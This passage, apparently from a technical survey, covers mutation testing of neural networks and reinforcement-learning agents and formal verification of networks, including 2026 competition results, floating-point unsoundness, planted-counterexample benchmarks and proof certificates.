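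These operators shrink weights but never change their sign. DeepMutation++'s neuron inversion always flips signs, and its Gaussian noise sometimes does. Kim and colleagues suspected that such abrupt changes produce mutants that any test set can kill.

Post-training mutants also vary a great deal from one application of an operator to the next, so MuFF checks their stability while it searches for a good λ:

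1. Apply the operator with a middle value of λ to 20 trained copies of the original, and measure the accuracy of the 20 results.
2. Compute the relative standard error, σ/(μ√k), where μ is the average accuracy, σ its standard deviation and k the number of results. If it is 5% or more, make 20 more, up to a total of 100.
3. If the error is still too large, try a smaller λ.
4. If the mutant is stable and the training data kill it, save it and try a smaller λ, to find one that is harder to kill. If the mutant survives, try a larger λ.

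Suppose the average accuracy is 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.30. The relative standard error is 8.4% with 20 results, 5.9% with 40 and 4.8% with 60, so MuFF stops at 60.

On four networks, MuFF took an average of 339 seconds per mutant, making it 61 times faster than DeepCrime, which took 20,545 seconds. DeepMutation++ took only 23 seconds, but it didn't check whether its mutants were stable or killable. MuFF's mutants were also better at distinguishing strong test sets from weak ones. Their average sensitivity (the relative drop in the mutation score with a weak test set) was 25 percentage points higher than DeepCrime's and 60 points higher than DeepMutation++'s. These averages include some sensitivities that Kim and colleagues assumed to be 100% because the weak test set yielded no stable, killable mutant.

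It is unknown how realistic MuFF's mutants are. The study of 86 real faults did not include them, and Kim and colleagues found that they activate the network's neurons in clearly different patterns from DeepCrime's mutants.

### Running fewer mutants, or less of each

Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, reduce the cost of running mutants. Their tool, DM#, groups mutants that behave alike and fully tests only one from each group:

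1. Run every mutant on a tiny sample of the test set, usually one input per class.
2. Treat each class's scores across these inputs as a signal, and use a Fourier transform to break it down into frequencies.
3. Compare the strengths of the frequencies between mutants. The distance between two mutants is the largest difference for any one class, because a mutation often affects only a few classes.
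4. Group similar mutants, test one random member of each group on the full test set, and copy its result to the rest.

On ten networks, DM# tested 35.71% fewer mutants and saved 28.38% of the time on average, with an average error of 0.72% in the mutation score. Testing a random 75% of the mutants saved 36.27% of the time, but the error was 8.50%. Grouping mutants by their raw outputs, without the Fourier step, made the error about 24 times larger.

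For eight of the ten networks, however, the test set killed every mutant, so predicting which ones would be killed was trivial. Predicting how many classes the tests would kill in each mutant, which determines DeepMutation's score, was harder. On those eight networks, the copied numbers were off by 0 to 1.5 classes on average.

*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* introduces Mure, a tool that speeds up mutation testing without changing its results. If a mutation changes only layer 8 of a ten-layer network, the first seven layers give the same results as in the original. Mure computes and stores these results once, then runs each mutant from its first altered layer. Ten such mutants need 7 + 10 · 3 = 37 layer computations instead of 100. The speedup shrinks when a mutation alters earlier layers, which becomes more likely as the share of mutated neurons grows.

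The Mure evaluation compared three methods on seven networks. Boundary sampling runs all the mutants, but only on inputs close to the border between two classes.

| Method | Time saved | Average error in score | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mure | 44.54% | 0 | 0 |
| DM# | 63.59% | 3.29% | 12.88% |
| Boundary sampling | 88.97% | 4.99% | 19.13% |

Ghanbari and Tavakkol had earlier tested DM# on the same seven combinations of architecture and dataset and found an average error of 0.80%. The later, higher figure is probably more reliable because it averages 300 runs per network, with repeated training and mutant generation, while theirs averages five.

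Neither DM# nor Mure reduces the training that pre-training mutants require, which is their main computational burden. DM# can group the mutants only after they have been trained. Mure has nothing to reuse, because retraining generally changes the weights in every layer.

### Selecting or predicting the expensive mutants

Testers can reduce the computation spent on training by making fewer pre-training mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski looked for settings of DeepCrime that give mutants both high resistance and high realism. A mutant is resistant if few inputs kill it and the inputs that kill it kill few other mutants. Its realism is how much it overlaps with the real fault. They found that the two qualities were largely independent, so testers cannot get one by selecting for the other.

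Ahmed and Makedonski used 62 of the 86 faults to sort the settings into 123 families, such as "delete 5% to 15% of the training data". They kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants reached the median for both resistance and realism. On the other 24 faults, this selection cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. The median resistance and realism hardly changed, but deleting mutants at random would also have left them about the same. The selection modestly raised the share of mutants that were good on both measures, from 22.1% to 26.6%.

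Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) try to avoid the retraining in *TensorMutation*. If training with a planted fault produces weights θ′ instead of the original weights θ, the difference Δ = θ′ − θ is the fault's effect on the weights. TensorMutation predicts Δ from the original network and a description of the fault, then adds it to the original weights. It makes the prediction with a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, in this case the neurons and connections of the network under test. Ahmed and colleagues used 71 small classifiers to build 25,252 pairs, each consisting of an original network and one of its DeepCrime mutants, and held back nine of the classifiers for testing.

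The predicted changes only roughly matched the real ones. On the nine unseen classifiers, the median cosine similarity between them was 0.227, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Measured by distance, the predictions were slightly worse than predicting no change at all. The resulting mutants nevertheless resembled real faults at least as well as the alternatives did. These are the median overlaps with 12 real faults:

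| Source of the mutants | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random change of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only TensorMutation's advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant, and 12 faults are too few to rank the others. The random changes imitate no particular fault, yet their overlap was almost as high as DeepCrime's, so much of the measured realism may depend on how badly a mutant damages the network rather than on which mistake it copies. This raises doubts about the earlier results too, because the study of 86 faults did not include random changes as a control.

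A difference in severity between a mutant and a real fault also directly limits their overlap. If the mutant fails on 10 inputs and the real fault on 1,000, the overlap cannot exceed 0.01, even if all 10 inputs are among the 1,000. For one of the 12 faults, this difference limited DeepCrime's overlap to 0.008. It might therefore take less effort to make realistic mutants by matching the severity of real faults than by copying their causes.

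### Agents trained by trial and error

Many learned controllers are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. They have no labelled test set, so developers judge an agent by the total reward it collects in an environment, usually a simulation of its task. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats each environment as a test. Suppose a mutated agent balances a pole on a cart as well as a healthy one in the standard simulation, but drops the pole when the cart is heavier. Only the environment with the heavier cart kills this mutant.

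The RLMutation framework plants faults in the training of a reinforcement learning agent. Most of its mutation operators come from records of real faults and from earlier mutation tools.

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| What the agent receives from the environment | Add noise to the reward; replace the next state and reward with ones from two unrelated moments; replace both with ones from a single unrelated moment; repeat the previous observation |
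| The agent's code | Ignore the end of an episode; put the rewards in the wrong order; fail to update the state after an action; use the wrong loss function |
| The agent's network | Change the activation function; change the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights |

The operators in the first row imitate problems such as faulty sensors, and testers can choose the share of training steps they affect.

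Earlier work on mutating such agents divided the mutated agent's average reward by the healthy agent's and counted the mutant as killed if the ratio fell below a threshold. This is unreliable, as it is with classifiers, because retraining both agents with new random seeds can change the result. Tambon and colleagues compared this ratio with definitions based on groups of agents, including the statistical one used by DeepCrime. The choice of definition affected which mutants counted as killed and which test environments RLMutation generated.

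An environment very close to the standard one adds little as a test, while in an extreme one even healthy agents fail, which hides the effect of the mutation. RLMutation therefore looks for environments at the limit of what healthy agents can handle. It varies physical parameters of the simulation, such as the masses of the cart and the pole, and finds the limit by binary search:

1. Set one parameter to the most extreme value allowed and run the healthy agents. If their rewards do not differ significantly from those in the standard environment, keep this value.
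2. Otherwise, try the value halfway between the standard one and the extreme one.
3. If the rewards differ, continue in the half nearer the standard value. If they do not, continue in the other half.
4. Stop when the remaining range is narrow enough, and keep the most extreme value at which the healthy agents still performed normally.

Suppose the cart's standard mass is 1, the largest allowed is 17, and healthy agents cope with anything up to 6.5. The search tries 17, 9, 5, 7 and 6, and settles on 6. If a mutated agent earns much less reward with this cart, the heavier cart alone cannot explain the failure, because healthy agents cope with it. Searching in both directions for two parameters gives four environments. RLMutation then searches between neighbouring ones, which gives eight environments, and then 16. The search takes relatively little computation because it uses only healthy agents,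 so the mutants don't have to run in every candidate environment.

With several environments, RLMutation can also look for combinations of faults that are harder to detect than single faults. It first drops any fault that every environment kills or that none does, then combines the rest. Suppose environments A, B and C kill one mutant, B, C and D kill another, and only B kills the mutant with both faults. The combined mutant is the hardest of the three to kill, because any set of environments that kills it also kills the other two. Tambon and colleagues found useful combinations even with few operators and environments. They also show that faults can partly hide each other, which testing one fault at a time would miss.

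Deepak-George Thomas and colleagues presented a later tool, muPRL, in 2024. Its operators are based on a new classification of real faults in reinforcement learning programs, collected from code repositories. The team tested muPRL on test generators, which are programs that automatically produce scenarios for an agent. The mutation scores distinguished strong generators from weak ones, so developers can use them to judge whether the generated scenarios are demanding enough. Like MuFF's sensitivity to weak test sets, this result shows that the mutants are useful for comparing tests, but not that they fail in the same scenarios as agents with real faults.

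## From pixel noise to richer properties, 2018 to 2026

Unlike mutation testing, a proof needs a written property. For image classifiers, that property has mostly been local robustness. Other networks allow more useful properties, and the 2026 verification competition included many of them. The last two columns give the best tool's results on each set of problems, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

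| Property | Network | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules, stability, monotonicity | Bearing-life estimator | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Output ranges, monotonicity | Database and video components | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Physical limits | Power-flow predictor | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Comparison of two networks | ACAS Xu | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Monotonicity | ACAS Xu | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Robustness to camera motion | Indoor object classifiers | 100 | 93 | 6 |
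| Robustness to generated shifts | Digit classifier | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Same answer for paraphrases | Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

These shares depend heavily on which problems each set's proposers chose, so they do not show which kinds of property are hardest to prove.

### If-then rules and monotonicity

An if-then rule gives a range for each input and a range in which the output must then stay:

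if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every input i, then L ≤ f(x) ≤ U

The original ACAS Xu properties have much the same form. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents a newer case, a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part such as a bearing will last. The network comes from the supplier Collins Aerospace and reads 400 to 800 sensor values recorded over time. Its estimates are for maintenance on the ground, according to *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary by EASA, the European aviation regulator.

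Besides if-then rules, the benchmark includes stability, which is local robustness for a network that outputs a number. If 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must not move too far. It also includes monotonicity, the common-sense requirement that a more worn bearing should not get a longer estimate. If the inputs x rise with wear, a local version at a test point x₀ is

for every x with x₀ ≤ x ≤ x₀ + s, f(x) ≤ f(x₀)

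where the shift s is 5% to 20%. Because x₀ is fixed, f(x₀) is a known number, and this is just another if-then rule. It is also weaker than full monotonicity. Suppose the estimate is 100 hours at x₀, falls to 60 as wear increases, and then climbs back to 80. The local property holds, because 80 is less than 100, but the estimate still rises while the bearing gets worse.

Seven tools settled all 62 problems in 2026. The engineers wanted the requirements to hold for all inputs, but Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced them with local properties at points from the test set and left the error of this approximation to future work. The 45 proofs therefore do not guarantee that the requirements hold for every possible sequence of readings.

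Output ranges also matter for networks that replace ordinary code in databases. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) collects several, including the learned index, which predicts a record's position from its key. A developer can test the index on every key in the database, but Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) note in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that the output for a missing key can be arbitrary. A proof covers both stored and missing keys. For example, if keys from 5,000 to 5,200 belong at positions 300 to 310 and the database tolerates an error of 20, every key in that interval must get a prediction between 280 and 330.

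α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties of these components, some of them for networks with tens of millions of parameters. The slides for *NN4SysBench* argue that verification suits such networks because they are simple and have "clear semantics". The correct position of a key is a matter of definition, unlike the correct label for a blurred photograph. However, the original learned index uses one network to choose among several others, and verifiers handle this switching poorly. The benchmark replaces them all with one larger network, so the proofs are about the replacement.

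### Physical limits

Grid operators have to choose generator settings that meet demand at the lowest cost without violating the physics of the grid. A network can predict these settings from the demand, or load, at each point. The property to prove is

for every load d near d₀, violation(d, f(d)) ≤ τ

where d₀ is a load with a known valid solution and τ is a tolerance. Four kinds of violation count: power that does not balance at a junction, an overloaded line, a generator outside its limits, and a voltage outside its limits.

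The competition's specification language could not express the sines and cosines in some of these formulas, so the proposers added these formulas to the network as extra layers. The combined network outputs the violation, and the property becomes an ordinary limit on an output, but the verifier also has to bound the sines and cosines.

The 62 proofs out of 69 are less impressive than they look, because the proposers adjusted the load changes and tolerances until a simple attack could no longer find a counterexample, which removed most of the easily refuted cases. A proof also doesn't show that the predicted settings are cheap, since they can stay within every limit and still waste fuel.

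### Comparing two runs or two networks

Full monotonicity concerns pairs of inputs:

for every x and x′ with x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Some safety properties compare several runs of a network. For example, a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return must not give a lower estimate for customers aged 20 to 40 than for customers aged 25 to 35. The tutorial *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses the usual name for such properties, "hypersafety".

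Fairness can take the same form. If x and x′ describe two loan applicants who differ only in sex, the property requires f(x) = f(x′). A proof would cover every such pair, including applicants who appear in no dataset. But it would not rule out indirect discrimination, because the network could still rely on an input correlated with sex, such as occupation. FairNNV, a fairness tool from the team behind the verifier NNV, came out in 2024, but the 2026 competition included no fairness verification problems.

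Equivalence compares two networks on the same input:

for every x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ

Engineers need to compare two networks when they retrain a network or quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits) and want to know whether its behaviour has changed. For example, f = b − max(0, b − a) computes the minimum of a and b, and g = b − max(0, 1.03b − a) is a copy with one slightly wrong weight. For a and b between 0 and 1, the two outputs never differ by more than 0.03. But a verifier that bounds each network separately finds that f can be as high as 1 and g as low as −0.03, so it can only prove that they differ by at most 1.03. To prove a tighter bound, the verifier has to track that both networks receive the same a and b.

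The competition's original language, VNN-LIB 1.0, made this difficult. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample as a list of conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input meets them all. Version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) criticised this limitation. The usual workaround was to merge two copies of the network into one large network that outputs, for example, f(x′) − f(x). As Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the verifier then cannot share bounds between the copies, and the merged file is not the one engineers deploy. Version 1.0 also had no formally defined syntax, so different tools accepted slightly different languages.

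Its developers announced version 2.0 on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025. It can express the comparison of f and g directly, here with δ = 0.05:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (or (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.05)
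            (> (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.05)))
```

A complete file also states the version and limits X[0] and X[1] to between 0 and 1. The line "isomorphic-to f" declares that g has the same structure as f but possibly different weights, so the verifier can reuse results it has already computed. For monotonicity, "equal-to f" declares a second run of the same network. Version 2.0 also allows conditions on hidden neurons and networks with several inputs, such as an image and a list of measurements.

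In the 2026 competition, every set in the main track came in both versions, and four sets in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Two of those four used the ACAS Xu networks, one to compare networks and the other to check monotonicity. On the comparison set, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems, and only three other tools settled any. On the monotonicity set, four tools refuted all 50 properties. These results are hard to interpret because Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of either set. There is no obvious reason why the networks' scores should rise steadily with distance or speed, so the counterexamples may not reveal errors in the networks.

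### Camera motion and generated shifts

Cameras move, and a small movement changes many pixels in a coordinated way that an ε-box around the image describes badly. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to compute what a camera would record as it moves. The property is

for every movement t between −r and r, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(image(t)) = c

where c is the correct object. To state this in VNN-LIB, the proposers recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and used the box between them. The box contains every image from the movement, so a proof about the box is also a proof about the movement. It also contains combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, so a counterexample may be spurious.

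The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The 93 proofs show that verifiers can handle the property, but they give a robot builder little practical assurance.

For many changes, such as different handwriting or weather, no scan provides the images. Another benchmark therefore uses a generative model G, which takes a clean image x₀ and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The property is

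for every z with ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ r, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(G(x₀, z)) = c

Here, the alteration slants a handwritten digit, and z₀ is a typical slant. G and the classifier are joined into one network, as with the generated camera images for the taxiing aircraft. Six tools settled all 72 problems.

### Boxes around sentences

Text has no equivalent of slight pixel noise, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The safeNLP benchmark tries to capture meaning instead. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other concerns harmful medical advice. The benchmark builds its properties as follows:

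1. Take a sentence from the class that the network should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters or words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant to an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, using a separate language model.
4. Find the smallest box B that contains all these embeddings.

The classifier, a small network with 128 hidden neurons, takes only the embedding z as input. The property holds if the classifier assigns every z in B to the correct class.

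A proof of this property covers only paraphrases that fall inside the box. SafeNLP builds that box from a sample of generated variants, so a new paraphrase may fall outside it. If a new paraphrase had a 95% chance of falling within the box's range in each of the 30 dimensions, and the dimensions were independent, it would fall inside the whole box only 21% of the time. MetaRoom's box does not have this gap because it contains every image from the stated movement.

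The box can also be too large. It contains points that are not the embedding of any sentence, so many of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. It may also contain sentences with a different meaning, in which case the property requires a wrong answer. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between sentences and regions of numbers the embedding gap. They propose generating new variants of a verified region's sentences to measure how well the region generalises. This estimates how many paraphrases the proof covers, but the estimate again depends on how the variants were made.

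### Specifying a pedestrian

The most important requirement for a driving network might be "if the image contains a pedestrian, report one". The second half is easy to formalise. In a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, at least one of the network's 845 candidate boxes must report the right object with enough confidence, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of the 72 problems. But nobody can write the first half as a condition on pixels, which is largely why engineers train networks to find pedestrians. The YOLO benchmark instead checks local robustness around particular images.

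Missing requirements are a more basic obstacle than slow verifiers, since even an infinitely fast verifier needs a property to prove. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls perception a strong point of neural networks but also the "hardest to verify", because the networks are large and the requirements are missing. He asks whether engineers could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space".

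A generative model can define the missing set of images. Suppose G(s, z) draws a street with a pedestrian at position s, and z controls the clothing and light. The property is then that the detector reports a pedestrian for every s and z in stated ranges. Like the taxiing proof, this assumes that G can draw everything the camera might see, and it also assumes that every picture contains a pedestrian. The competition has a related test in which a generator draws a road with a vehicle at a requested distance and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the requested and estimated distances to agree closely. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. A counterexample alone does not show whether the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or the other network estimated the distance wrongly.

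Another reply is to specify the whole system, because "the car never hits anyone" is a statement about positions, not pixels. Suppose a car needs 10 metres to stop and its network never overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by more than 2 metres. If the car brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 12 metres, it stops in time. The proof doesn't need to define what a pedestrian looks like, but it assumes the 2-metre limit, which someone still has to establish for a network that reads images. The proof also fails if the network misses the pedestrian altogether. An independent sensor can help. In a collision-avoidance system that Cofer describes, software compares the flight path planned by a network with one from a backup planner. The other aircraft in that system broadcasts its position by radio, which pedestrians don't do.

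Engineers can also derive specifications from data, as safeNLP does. Cofer lists another method, which looks for patterns of active neurons that accompany a desired output. If every training image that produces a certain pattern shows a pedestrian, a verifier can try to prove that the network reports a pedestrian for every input with that pattern. This assumes that the pattern also indicates a pedestrian in new images. If a shop-window mannequin produces it, the network will wrongly report a pedestrian even though the proof is valid.

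## When verifiers are wrong, 2020 to 2026

Even when engineers have chosen the right property, a verifier can report "proved" when the property is false. The verifier may contain a bug, or its proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. The second problem arises because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, whereas computers round the result of every step.

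### Sums that depend on their order

Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1004 to 1000, so the order of a sum changes the answer:

(1000 + 4) − 1000 = 0
(1000 − 1000) + 4 = 4

Real computers have the same problem with larger numbers. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, this already happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

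A neuron may add up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once. A GPU splits the sum into parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. The same weights and the same input can therefore give slightly different outputs.

### Proved networks that misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They used the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues to prove two image classifiers locally robust around 32 images each, which they had altered so that each proof only just succeeded. They then ran the classifiers with five standard ways of computing the same layers and looked for misclassified images within the distance proved safe. They found at least one for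 82 of the 320 combinations of classifier, image and method. The fastest and least accurate method accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose borderline images, so this failure rate does not apply to ordinary ones. Their search never succeeded when the correct class led by more than about 0.0003 at the most promising image. CROWN's loose bounds also gave some protection. It proved robustness around 29 of the 32 original digit images but around none of the borderline versions, so it made no false claims about the borderline versions.

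A safety margin does not protect against someone who can choose the weights, because a network can magnify a rounding error to any size. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN also gave a wrong result. This matters to a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network.

Some verifiers guard against rounding by rounding outwards, which means rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this is not enough if the running network may add in a different order. On the three-digit computer, a verifier might calculate

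4 + 4 + 2 + 1000 − 1000 = 10

Every intermediate result (8, 10 and 1010) is exact, so outward rounding changes nothing, and the verifier computes a sum of exactly 10. A computer that starts with 1000 and adds the small numbers one at a time rounds each of them away and ends with 0.

Szász and colleagues also built five classifiers for images of digits whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the calculation. On one GPU, with one software library, one of these classifiers had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, detected its problem. But every verifier missed a classifier that misbehaved at a different precision from the one the verifier used. All eight also missed the hardest order-dependent classifier, although it did not misbehave in any environment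 tested.

### Testing verifiers against known answers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which developers have mostly looked for by comparing the results of different verifiers. If one tool reports a property as proved and another finds a valid counterexample, the first tool is wrong. But a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

This happened in the 2023 competition. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs of every property of a set of vision transformers, which are image networks with a more complicated structure. No other tool could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, responded with a benchmark of 26 small networks containing 206 planted counterexamples. They built it as follows:

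1. Choose random inputs and, for half of them, a nearby input to serve as the planted counterexample.
2. Train the network to misclassify the planted inputs by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make it robust everywhere else.
3. Attack the finished network heavily and keep only the counterexamples that the attacks miss.

The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The planted counterexamples are hard to find because they lie in very small regions. In two of the networks, they were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, although the search region extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

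The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On two networks with a total of ten planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all ten false properties when they split on neurons. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. For layers that average patches of an image, the library computed bounds as if the patches always sat edge to edge, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did not. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, because both had it. The developers have since fixed it.

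Marabou wrongly reported that it had proved 19 of 20 false properties for vision transformers and all ten for another network. Its developers suspected that the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi was at fault, but the exact cause remains unknown. Zhou and colleagues also tested verifiers with deliberately inserted bugs, which amounts to mutation testing of the verifier.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses networks built from logic formulas, similar to the networks in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Edoardo Manino, who proposed it, generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones. Half of each network evaluates the formula, and the other half rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false counterexamples.

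A third check can be used without knowing whether the property is true. For any concrete input, every neuron's value must lie within the limits the verifier has computed. In the example network, a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) equals 2 when both inputs are 1, so a verifier that computes an upper limit of 1.5 for a₁ has a bug. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes such a check.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

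The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the main track, where an invalid or missing counterexample also counts as incorrect:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
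| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 on generated shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Generated road images |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |

The other five tools, including PyRAT and the AI-written Vibecheck, had no incorrect results.

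The totals count false proofs and faulty counterexamples together, though faulty counterexamples are much less dangerous because anyone can expose them by running the network. Agate, a new tool, had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. It had 661 errors on the sentence classifiers, where other tools refuted 662 properties, so it had probably found real counterexamples and written them out incorrectly. NeuralSAT's errors on the same benchmark lowered its score from 9,630 points to −3,270.

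The competition probably also misses some false proofs, because it penalises a tool for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports a property as proved if the values it finds do not violate it. Its developer calls these results unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct. ACT received full credit for all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. The properties may all be true, but the proposers had removed most of the ones for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to detect. The organisers are considering using known answers directly where they exist.

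### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. The organisers of the 2025 competition found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth.

The tolerance made more proofs count as wrong. In the example network, y never exceeds 2, so the property "y is below 2.0000005" is true. But with a tolerance of one millionth, the input that gives y = 2 counts as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property loses 150 points. In the 2025 competition, the tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT.

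In 2026, the organisers ran every submitted counterexample with one fixed version of the software on a CPU and applied a new rule:

- If the input and output violate the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and shows that any competing proof is wrong.
- If the input is within the allowed set but the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but does not count against anyone else's proof.
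- Any other counterexample is incorrect.

The rule keeps near misses from counting against correct proofs and makes the scoring repeatable. But the reference run also rounds its results, so a different machine could still produce a different verdict on a borderline case.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier normally reports a successful proof as a single word, which nobody can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. Only the checker needs to be correct, because if a bug in the verifier made a proof wrong, its certificate would fail the check.

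The certificate is a tree. Each branching point splits a neuron into its on and off cases, and each leaf shows that its case contains no counterexample. To prove that y is below 2.5 in the example network, the tree needs the same three cases as Reluplex. In the case where both neurons are on, the verifier has these equations:

y = a₁ + a₂
a₁ = z₁
a₂ = z₂
z₁ = x₁ + x₂
z₂ = x₁ − x₂

The leaf stores one multiplier per equation, here 1 for all five. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which leaves y = 2x₁. Since x₁ is at most 1, y cannot reach 2.5. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear case is impossible. The verifier may take a long time to find the splits and multipliers, but the checker only does the arithmetic and confirms that the splits cover every case. The certificate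 can also include small proofs of tightened limits, such as a₂ ≤ 2 when the first neuron is off.

On the ACAS Xu networks, producing certificates succeeded in almost all cases and added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than the original verification. But the method applies to simplex-based verifiers and piecewise linear networks, while the fastest verifiers rely on bound propagation. Certificates can also be large. β-CROWN examined about 200,000 cases per property on one oval20 network, so a certificate of this kind might need around 100,000 leaves.

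In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) try to make the proof smaller by replacing the network with a smaller one that over-approximates it. For example, if the small network's output is never lower than the original's and always stays below 2.5, the original's output must also stay below 2.5. If the property fails on the small network, the method refines that network and tries again. It produces a certificate only after a verifier has proved the property, so the search can use any verifier, including one that cannot produce certificates. The first part of the certificate proves the property for the small network, and the second proves that the small network over-approximates the original. Ladner and colleagues also cite *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by NeuralSAT's developers.

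The checker itself can contain bugs, and Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* recommends writing the checker in a functional programming language, which makes it practical to prove the checker sound. Engineers can write the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Proving a whole verifier sound this way is usually infeasible because verifiers are large and heavily optimised for speed.

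The competition does not yet require certificates. Its organisers describe this as a longer-term goal.

### Matching the proof to the running network

A certificate normally describes the network as computed with real numbers, so even checking it perfectly does not remove the rounding problem. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations, but its developers claim this only for CPUs, and in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU. *No Soundness in the Real World* did not test PyRAT, but its argument about the order of additions applies to any verifier that follows only one order. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers the rounding problem for proofs that limit how quickly a network's output can change.

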